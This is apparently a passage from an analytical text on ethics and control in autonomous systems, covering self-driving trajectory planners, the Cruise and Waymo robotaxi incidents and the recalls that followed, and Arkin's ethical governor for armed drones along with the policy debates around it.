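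The car can sense in every direction and probably detects objects better in the dark. The driver is better at interpreting an unusual scene but may have been reading a moment ago. Gerdes and Thornton treat the choice between them as one to settle by a rule, since either the driver or the car must have final authority. They note that some airliner makers have given it to the pilot and others to the computer. They leave the question open for cars and suggest that the answer depends on whether people come to see these vehicles as better cars or as robots with their own responsibilities.

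A driver who grabs the wheel may have noticed something the sensors missed, which is the best argument for the button. But if the car predicts a crash in two seconds and hands over to a distracted passenger, the passenger has no time to use their judgement. Designers could therefore let drivers intervene at any time but forbid the car to hand over in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. This would not help with a driver who panics, and designers cannot use a rule about authority to predict which drivers will.

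### Helmets and heavy cars

The Stanford rules use simple categories partly because of a thought experiment, which Gerdes and Thornton credit to the transport researcher Noah Goodall and D'Amato and colleagues credit to the philosopher Patrick Lin. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A controller that minimises expected injury hits the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. If all cars did this, wearing a helmet would make a rider a target, and some riders would stop wearing one. The same calculation would direct crashes towards people who had paid for safer cars.

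The controller's calculation is correct for a single crash, but it omits how a known policy affects people's behavior beforehand. A designer could try to add that effect to the cost function, but would then have to predict helmet use as well as trajectories. The Stanford rules avoid the problem by treating both riders alike.

Current sensors could not make many of these distinctions anyway. According to Hölzer, cars cannot reliably recognise age or gender, and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. Small children are also harder to detect than adults, so even a rule that treats everyone alike can protect them less.

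### Munich's planner for sharing out risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), from the Technical University of Munich, describes a planner that generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user nearby. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate is based on American crash records and depends on speed, mass, the angle and point of impact, and whether a vehicle's body protects the person. It ignores age, gender and damage to property.

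The planner then sorts the paths into four levels of validity. Among other requirements, a path in the top level must stay below a *maximum acceptable risk*. The planner always picks from the best level available, so, as with slack variables, it always returns a path. Among fully valid paths, it weighs risk against comfort and progress. If none is valid, it considers only risk.

The cost of risk combines four principles:

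J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk to everyone involved. J_E is the average difference in risk between any two people. J_M reflects the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, an idea adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. J_R gives less weight to people responsible for the danger. The fifth principle is the maximum acceptable risk.

Suppose the car is driving between a lorry and a cyclist. If it keeps nearer to the cyclist, the risk is 1 for its passenger and 5 for the cyclist, in some small unit. If it keeps nearer to the lorry, the risks are 4 and 3. The average risk is lower near the cyclist (3 against 3.5), but the difference between the two people's risks is smaller near the lorry (1 against 4). Under the worst-harm principle, the car ignores how likely each collision is and steers away from whichever would do the most damage, presumably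 the one with the lorry.

The responsibility principle is the most contentious. If a pedestrian breaks the rules and the planner sets his responsibility at 0.5, only half of his risk counts in the average. Any reduction would be hard to justify for a six-year-old. Geisslinger and colleagues always keep responsibility below 1, so everyone's risk still counts to some degree. They concede that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger, and they leave the size of the reduction to future research.

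The planner also has a version of the helmet problem. Suppose its car weighs 1,500 kilograms and hits a stationary car at 10 metres per second. Its harm formula gives a change in the other car's speed of 6 metres per second if that car weighs 1,000 kilograms, and 3.75 if it weighs 2,500. Other things being equal, the planner therefore favours hitting the heavier car. That may be less perverse than it sounds, since heavy cars, unlike helmets, endanger everyone else.

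### Results from 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues first tested the planner with equal weights. In a later dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Geisslinger used a survey to set the weights at 53% for average risk, 35% for worst harm and 12% for equality. The 247 respondents were mostly young men, and mostly German, so their answers do not establish the social consensus the researchers hope for.

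The table gives the total harm from crashes in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The standard planner ignores risk, and the selfish one minimises only the risk to its own car.

| Harm to | Standard | Selfish | Average risk only | Combined principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The self-driving car's occupants | 12.30 | 8.97 | 9.32 | 9.48 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people | 7.75 | 3.41 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
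| People in other vehicles | 8.63 | 3.16 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Everyone | 28.68 | 15.54 | 14.90 | 15.21 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined principles cut harm to unprotected people by more than half. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm to the self-driving car, but people in other vehicles took on about twice as much of it as that car did (1.07 against 0.51). Most of the overall improvement comes from considering risk at all, which even the selfish planner does. Minimising the average alone did about as well as the full combination, and with so few crashes the small differences may be due to chance.

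Equality on its own did badly, with a total of 20.24. A planner can equalise two risks by raising the lower one, which helps nobody.

The maximum acceptable risk also changes everyday driving decisions. In one scenario, a car without a limit overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic. With a limit of one in ten million, the same car stayed behind, although it had no rule about scooters. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have neglected such routine decisions in favour of rare crashes. Across the 2,000 scenarios, a limit of one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. With a limit ten times stricter, total harm rose again to 12.73, probably because the simulated drivers do not react and run into a car that hesitates.

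For the same reason, Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle. Many of the scenarios are also deliberately difficult, so the totals are weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

### Risk from other people's point of view

According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* for taking some ethical principles out of context and combining ones that can conflict. Tolksdorf and colleagues also argue that the planner considers risk only from the self-driving car's perspective, whereas a driver with that car in his blind spot faces a different risk.

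The objection is partly right. The Munich harm formula does estimate different injuries for a cyclist and a lorry driver in the same crash, but it does not account for what each of them can see or expect.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a model predictive controller that can minimise the car's own risk, other road users' risk, or the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising the average raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with minimising the car's risk alone, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other road users' risk produced the highest combined risk, because it exposed the car to a lot of danger for little extra benefit to others.

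The car also drove differently depending on how predictable it was to others. When merging, it took a narrow gap if other drivers could easily anticipate its movements, and otherwise waited for a wider one.

These percentages are based on the controller's own estimates of risk, whereas the Munich figures are counts of simulated crashes. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because there are almost no models of what other people expect a car to do. They found that the neural network they used to predict traffic often gave physically impossible forecasts, and they replaced those with forecasts from a simpler model. The Munich planner relies on the same network, so some of the risks it distributes may be wrong.

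## Robotaxis on public roads: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

The Stanford and Munich planners choose a path by predicting collisions with road users that the car can detect. Two driverless taxi fleets in American cities failed in ways that such predictions miss. In 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman its software had lost track of. In 2025 and 2026, cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes, both of which are wrong even when no collision follows.

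### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with regulators. It published both reports in January 2024.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco and set off when it turned green. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still struck her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath.

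The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. A side camera had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. The car therefore drove towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching more than 7 miles per hour. It stopped early only because one wheel was turning at an unexpected speed, which the software treated as a fault. The woman survived with serious injuries.

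Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the Cruise car would probably not be at fault for the first impact, since the Nissan threw the pedestrian in front of it too late for braking to help. The dragging was different, because the car had already stopped and its software then made it move again. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without checking.

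### Minimal risk condition

The pull-over was an attempt to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the road version of a fallback. SAE International, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses this term for a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Designers often fix the response in advance for each type of event, so despite the name, it is not necessarily the option with the least risk. If the software misidentifies the type of event, it carries out the wrong response.

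As a rough calculation, suppose that moving off with a person underneath is certain to injure them seriously, and that staying in the lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious injury because another car might run into the back. The car should then stay where it is whenever the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds 1 in 1,000. An estimate below that threshold can't be justified when the car has just registered an impact and a pedestrian was nearby a moment earlier.

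Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay put after such a collision. It estimated in its recall notice that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about 3 to 27 such crashes in 271 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by mid-2026.

Staying put is also a fixed fallback, and it would be a bad one on a level crossing. It is better to check the fallback before starting it, as the F-16's computer checks its sensors before pulling up. A car could wait a few seconds while a remote operator looks through its cameras.

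### School buses and a rule in the wrong place

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

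Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. If a car waiting for a bus calculated that it might be in the way, it moved off. The rule was reasonable, but here it overrode a more important one. An equivalent error under the Stanford rules would be hitting a pedestrian to avoid hitting a parked van.

The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The behaviour began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. The new predictions caused the software to wrongly classify cars as obstructing a bus. A separate filter that enforces the limits therefore lets engineers update the main controller freely only if the filter doesn't rely on anything the update changes.

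Waymo counted 12 police citations and no collisions, and recalled 3,067 cars after it had already installed the new software. But on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after the month in which Waymo said it had finished the update. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. This is mildly encouraging, though a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees it and writes it up.

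### Closed lanes and a police roadblock

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that this happened because the cars sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

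The second cause is more interesting here. A car that swerves through a row of cones to avoid a hazard in its own lane enters a space reserved for people on foot. Even if its sensors find that space empty, the cones are there because workers and machines may enter at any time, and the workers rely on traffic staying out. A planner that treats the cones only as obstacles to steer between does not account for this.

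Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November.

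In one of the incidents, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco caught up with a *traffic break*, in which highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The car tried to pass. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

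In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the police because an officer weaving with lights on is plainly not inviting anyone to overtake. He concludes that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of applying rules. He is right, although this particular case could also be covered by a simple rule against passing an emergency vehicle that is blocking the road. It is hard to list all such rules before a car meets the situations they cover.

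On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept offering driverless rides on ordinary streets.

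On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which Rivers describes as covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent remedy for it by the end of the month, so the cars stayed off freeways. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and it followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car was following an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

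An officer's signal to stop still applies when a lorry drives between the officer and the car. The Cruise car failed in a related way when its software stopped tracking the woman although she was still there. In both cases, the controller needed to remember a person its sensors no longer picked out.

### Regulation as a slower feedback loop

A robotaxi measures its surroundings and corrects its steering many times a second. This feedback loop sits inside a slower one that corrects the software. In the slower loop, the controlled process is the whole fleet, and the sensors are crash reports, police citations, school-bus cameras and bystanders' videos. The company's safety staff and the regulators act as the controller, and they can change the software, restrict where the cars drive or withdraw a permit.

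| Fault | First known event | Software change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a stopped school bus too early | 22 September 2025 | 5–17 November 2025 | NHTSA opened an inquiry into further incidents |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 16–29 June 2026 | Eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | 6 November 2026 (partial) | Three entries on 9 November, then California's bar |

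In the school bus case, the first car was corrected 44 days after the first known event. The update then reached the whole fleet in under two weeks, and no regulator could correct 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But the faulty August release had spread the same way. Seven Waymo cars misread a row of cones, or ranked it too low, on a single day, whereas when one human driver misreads the cones, the next may well read them correctly.

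Restricting the cars is much faster than repairing them. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving within a day of the events of 18 May. Waymo also tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a remedy for flooding, because on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA accepted the tighter limits only as an interim measure and required an amended report describing the repair. A restriction only keeps the car away from situations it can't handle, and a company under commercial pressure may lift it too soon. Waymo's freeway service was suspended, resumed and suspended again within six months.

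The outer loop can also be misled by its measurements, as in the example of the worker with his thermometer under the cold tap. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff did not tell regulators about the dragging but tried to show them the full video, which a poor internet connection may have kept some regulators from seeing. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise is the only company to have lost both its deployment and driverless testing permits.

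California has since improved its ability to monitor and control driverless cars. Under rules adopted in 2026, police can cite a driverless car (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026). Emergency officials can also send companies a temporary no-entry zone, according to Sierra Daily News. Cars inside must leave, no others may enter, and a company whose cars break the rule can lose its permit. The zone is a geofence that a public official draws while the cars are on the road, so the moral judgement behind it comes from someone with the authority to make it. Such a zone would have been little help with the traffic break on 6 November, which moved along the freeway and needed an immediate response.

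### Waymo's safety record

Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune reported this figure alongside the freeway ban in November. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes. That works out to about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles against 3.8. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the reduction was greater for pedestrians and cyclists.

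Waymo's published method calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. It gives more weight to the places where Waymo's cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. It counts crashes for both Waymo and human drivers regardless of who caused them. The human rate covers everyone who drives in those areas, including people who are drunk or looking at a phone, so the 82% figure does not measure how Waymo compares with a sober taxi driver.

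The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, did its own comparison over about 50 million miles. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. This is a reason to doubt the exact percentage, but only a very large error would reverse the result.

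### Whether a good average excuses a specific breach

A consequentialist can make a good case for Waymo. The closed-lane events of autumn 2026 injured nobody, while the cars apparently prevented hundreds of injury crashes. If a ban sent passengers back to human drivers, it would add about three injury crashes per million miles at Waymo's average rates. People also drive into construction zones and past school buses. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses improperly before it decided on the 2025 recall. That comparison makes sense if the question is whether the car is worse than the driver it replaces.

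The figures are weaker evidence about freeways than this argument needs, because Waymo's cars had carried passengers on freeways for only a short part of the period. Freeways also have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the saving there could be well below three. The eleven harmless entries aren't much reassurance either. If each entry independently had a 24% chance of injuring someone, eleven in a row would still pass without injury about one time in twenty. The true risk is probably far lower, but eleven entries are too few to establish that.

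A deontologist objects to the whole calculation. Drivers owe a duty to the children getting off a school bus and to each road worker they pass, and a fleet's record of preventing crashes elsewhere does not cancel it. The law already treats human drivers this way, since thirty years without an accident do not entitle anyone to drive past a school bus's stop arm. If a good average safety record can excuse breaking a rule, that rule is a soft constraint, even if its designers call it a hard one.

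The two sides are partly answering different questions. Waymo's record is strong evidence on whether cities should allow robotaxis at all, and banning the whole fleet for entering coned-off lanes would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. But Waymo could stay off freeways while it repaired the fault and keep carrying passengers on city streets, so keeping the other benefits did not require accepting the closed-lane entries. Even a consequentialist should therefore compare the faulty fleet with the repaired one as well as with human drivers.

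California's order roughly follows this reasoning. It let the street service continue, but the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it allows them back on freeways. Better average performance won't satisfy that condition. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

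## Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots

Unlike a robotaxi, an armed robot may kill people when it works as intended, so its limits have to separate killing that the laws of war allow from killing that they forbid. In 2009 Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with funding from the US Army, built a prototype called the *ethical governor* for this purpose. It sits between a drone's behavioural controller (the nominal controller) and its actuators, which include the weapons. When the controller sends a command to fire, the governor passes, changes or blocks it. If it blocks the command, it also reports the reason to the planning software and the operator. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe it in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* as largely a "bolt-on component", much like the safety filters on aircraft.

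### From evidence to permission

Each time the controller proposes an action, the governor first turns sensor data, mission details and outside intelligence into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a medical facility". The design assumes that the drone's perception software labels each possible target, for example as a combatant or a noncombatant, and gives each label a degree of certainty. The required certainty is set before the mission.

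It then compares them with two kinds of rule. *Prohibitions* come mainly from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking cultural property, which applies if an identified target is near a cultural landmark. *Obligations* come from the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when and where forces may fight on a particular mission. The governor checks everything in a fixed order:

1. Someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need.
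2. The certainty about the target must be high enough.
3. No prohibition may apply. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the drone asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. At least one obligation must apply.
5. The expected harm to civilians must be proportionate.

If any check fails, the drone does not fire. The fourth check is unusual because it passes a lethal command only if some rule requires it, whereas a geofence filter passes every command that breaks no rule. The drone therefore holds its fire when it has no orders to shoot. But missing evidence can lead it to fire on a protected site, such as a hospital that isn't on the map, because a prohibition applies only when the governor has a statement that triggers it.

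### Pricing civilian harm

The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The prototype replaces this comparison with a table. A person rates the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5, and the table sets how much *collateral damage*, or incidental harm to civilians and their property, is allowed for that rating.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage permitted |
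|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin's group made these values up for illustration. Still, "high" is the top category, so a rating of 5 removes the limit, an exemption the legal test does not allow.

The governor discards every point of release that breaks a prohibition, then searches the remaining points within the ceiling for the one with the least expected harm. It treats the prohibitions as hard constraints and casualties as a cost to minimize, the same combination of constraints and costs as in Stanford's cars. Arkin and colleagues describe the prohibitions as deontological and the minimization of harm as utilitarian.

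### A cemetery and a taxi

In the first simulated scenario, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral. The behavioural controller, which Arkin's group had set to attack every enemy it identified, proposes to fire. The fighters are inside the permitted area, but the prototype classifies a cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and the drone continues its patrol. The scenario is based on a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

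In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Nothing prohibits attacking the convoy, and the rules of engagement require the drone to do so. The governor rejects weapon release points that would damage the hospital or the apartment building and selects one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi.

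The civilians in all three places are equally innocent, yet the program protects them differently. A prohibition protects the hospital regardless of the convoy's military value. The apartment building is protected only because the convoy has a low rating, and a rating of 5 would remove that protection. The program merely counts the people in the taxi as collateral damage. It also does less to minimise civilian harm than it appears to, because it tries the most effective weapon first and stops once it finds an acceptable release point. It would therefore not have tried a less destructive weapon that might have spared the taxi too.

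Translating the law into code also changed it. The rule quoted in the prototype forbids making a hospital the object of an attack, but the program is stricter and forbids any damage to a hospital. A programmer also has to choose how many metres count as "near" a cultural landmark.

These two runs show that the logic works when its inputs are correct. They don't show how often it would make the right decision in a war, because the simulations contained no mislabelled civilians, outdated maps, or enemies who had learned that cemeteries were safe and gathered there. Arkin's larger hypothesis is that autonomous systems could eventually behave more humanely than soldiers. Testing that would require comparing them with soldiers, and at the real funeral the humans reached the same decision without a governor. Weng's interview with Arkin, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), confirms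 that the group never intended to field the prototype.

### Guilt as a running total

A second component, the *ethical adaptor*, checks the governor's predictions afterwards. If the observed damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set amount, the adaptor adds to a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt. They stress that the robot feels nothing and that the number only restricts what it may do next. Leaving out an offset that is zero in their example, the formula is

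guilt = a(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + w₄n₄)

The four quantities n are friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and excess damage to civilian buildings. The weights w reflect how serious each one is, and a gets smaller as the mission gets more important.

In the worked example, an attack kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building, though the governor had predicted neither. With a set to 0.75 and weights of 1, 50 and 25 for the last three quantities, the guilt is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75, which disables the most destructive weapons. A second misjudged attack raises the total to its maximum of 100 and disables the remaining weapons, though the drone can still do reconnaissance. Only an operator's override can lower the total during a mission, so the feedback loop itself can only restrict the drone further.

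Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily, but the design has weaknesses that better weights would not fix. The adaptor responds more to the gap between predicted and actual harm than to the harm itself, so the total does not rise if the taxi's occupants die as the governor predicted. The same mistake also adds half as much on a mission of high importance (38.5) as on one of low importance (77). Finally, the adaptor depends on what somebody observes. In the example, ground forces discovered the two deaths. Without their report, only the building would have counted, adding 18.75.

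Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a similar total for autonomous machines in general. Their filter chooses the command u that minimises

|u − u_requested|² + ηΨ

where Ψ is a weighted sum of how far the command breaks each norm and η sets the strength of the correction. "Mechanical guilt" adds up these violations over time, multiplying each by a discount factor γ once for every step since the start:

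G = Ψ₀ + γΨ₁ + γ²Ψ₂ + …

Arkin's adaptor was already keeping a running total in 2009. Batzorig and colleagues overlook this when they present their cumulative signal as an advance on Arkin's governor, which judges individual actions. The adaptor uses its total to take away the robot's weapons, whereas mechanical guilt is a figure for human overseers and does not enter the filter's formula. The discounting is also odd for a record of misconduct, because with γ at 0.99, a violation after 100 steps counts only 37% as much as the same violation at the start.

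Their norms are soft constraints. If a robot requests a speed 2 units over a limit, and both η and the weight are 1, the filter removes only half a unit, because any further correction would add a larger penalty than it removes. In simulations of four agents crossing a shared space, the full version reduced near-collisions from 18.7% of time steps to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. That might be a good tradeoff for delivery robots in a warehouse, but a rule against bombing hospitals should not be a soft constraint.

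### From the battlefield to the sickroom

Arkin's group later adapted the governor to relationships between patients and caregivers. Early Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, and the loss of expression can damage the patient's relationship with their caregiver. In the interview with Weng, Arkin describes a robot that monitors both people, using rules from occupational therapy instead of the laws of war. The adaptor estimates the patient's shame and embarrassment and the caregiver's empathy, and the robot gives subtle non-verbal cues to keep those emotions within bounds. If the two start shouting, or one begins to walk out, the governor intervenes more strongly.

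The governor for armed robots restrains the robot, and its fallback is to do nothing. In the version for Parkinson's patients, the robot acts to influence people, so doing nothing can also be a mistake. Measurement is harder too, because the robot has to estimate the shame of somebody whose face may not show it. Arkin calls recognising a loss of dignity "the hard part". At the time of the interview, the group was testing the robot with people aged 50 or older, but not yet with Parkinson's patients.

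### Telling fighters from civilians

All the governor's decisions about force depend on the drone's ability to tell combatants from civilians. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that this ability was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected machines to surpass people at it eventually, because machines process data faster, can carry more kinds of sensors and can combine views from many places.

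Even an accurate classifier can label more civilians than fighters as targets when fighters are rare. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of fighters and mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters. In a town with 20 fighters and 980 civilians, it would label 19 fighters and 49 civilians as targets, so 72% of its targets would be civilians. On a battlefield with 900 fighters and 100 civilians, it would label 855 fighters and 5 civilians as targets, so under 1% would be civilians. A stricter certainty threshold helps only if the classifier's certainty figures are reliable.

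These numbers support Arkin's advice to Weng that such systems should be used for narrow tasks in high-intensity wars between states, not in counter-insurgency. But the governor's best-known success involves a Taliban funeral during a counter-insurgency, a setting that Arkin would now rule out.

The British computer scientist Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, argues that better sensors would not be enough to tell civilians from combatants. The law defines civilians mostly as people who are not combatants, and a man with a rifle may be a guerrilla or a farmer guarding his goats. Sharkey also objects that nobody has a scale for judging proportionality, and that words like "guilt" make people credit machines with abilities they lack.

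Arkin replies to most of these objections. A person, not the robot, rates the target's military necessity. If there is doubt about a target, the robot can look more closely before it fires, even at risk to itself, because it has no need for self-defence. This is Arkin's best point, since soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence, but a remotely piloted drone has the same advantage because nobody is on board. The reply on proportionality is only partial, because the table still equates a rating of military value with an amount of civilian harm.

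### Who answers for a war crime

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan report the philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection that somebody must be responsible for a war crime, and that it would be unjust to blame a commander for what a fully autonomous robot did. This objection would apply even if the robot recognised every civilian. They reply that armies already use weapons that act autonomously to some degree, such as cruise missiles, and that designers can make responsibility explicit.

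The *responsibility advisor* is software that checks the operator's authorisation and training date before a mission, then presents the mission's obligations one at a time, each with related cases from the news. The operator must accept every obligation, as well as every prohibition that has changed since their training, and then type their name to accept responsibility.

The advisor also handles overrides. One operator can stop an attack immediately, but permitting an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people, and the system notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues think it may be wise to leave out the second kind of override.

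In the proposed logic, an override reverses whatever the governor has decided, which creates a hazard. Suppose an operator uses an override to stop an attack, and the governor then withdraws its permission because the drone has detected a hospital nearby. The same override would now permit the attack, unless the software cancelled it first.

A typed name identifies whom to question after a disaster, but not whether that person deserves punishment for a labelling error they could not have foreseen, which was Sparrow's point. Arkin's group kept machine learning out of the ethical components so that people could inspect the rules, but today the target-recognition software would probably be a trained neural network, which is much harder to inspect.

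The prohibitions are easier to defend than the obligations. Arkin and colleagues note that the system could also warn a human who controls the weapon directly and require a second pull of the trigger. Used this way, the governor can only prevent or delay an attack. It could save a hospital that the pilot had overlooked, provided pilots did not start to treat the absence of a warning as approval. The obligations allow the machine to attack on its own, and most of Sparrow's and Sharkey's objections are to that.

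### What governments require

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revision left this wording unchanged (CNAS, 2023). According to the Arms Control Association, the directive requires a high-level review of proposed weapons but does not define "appropriate". An operator who accepts a list of obligations before take-off has arguably exercised human judgement, so a drone with Arkin's governor might satisfy that clause without anyone approving the individual attack. The drone would still have to be shown to work under realistic conditions, and two simulations are not enough to show that.

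The directive also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, according to Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that its planners had received new deadlines, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

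In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Xi called for keeping the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules for it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

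Bessent himself describes the scope of the agreement in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to "any military decisions" and then says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the first version, a person would have to take part in the decision to attack the convoy beside the hospital. Under the second, the drone could make that decision alone, because an attack on a few trucks is hardly a major operation.

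## Naval Postgraduate School: constraints written into mission orders

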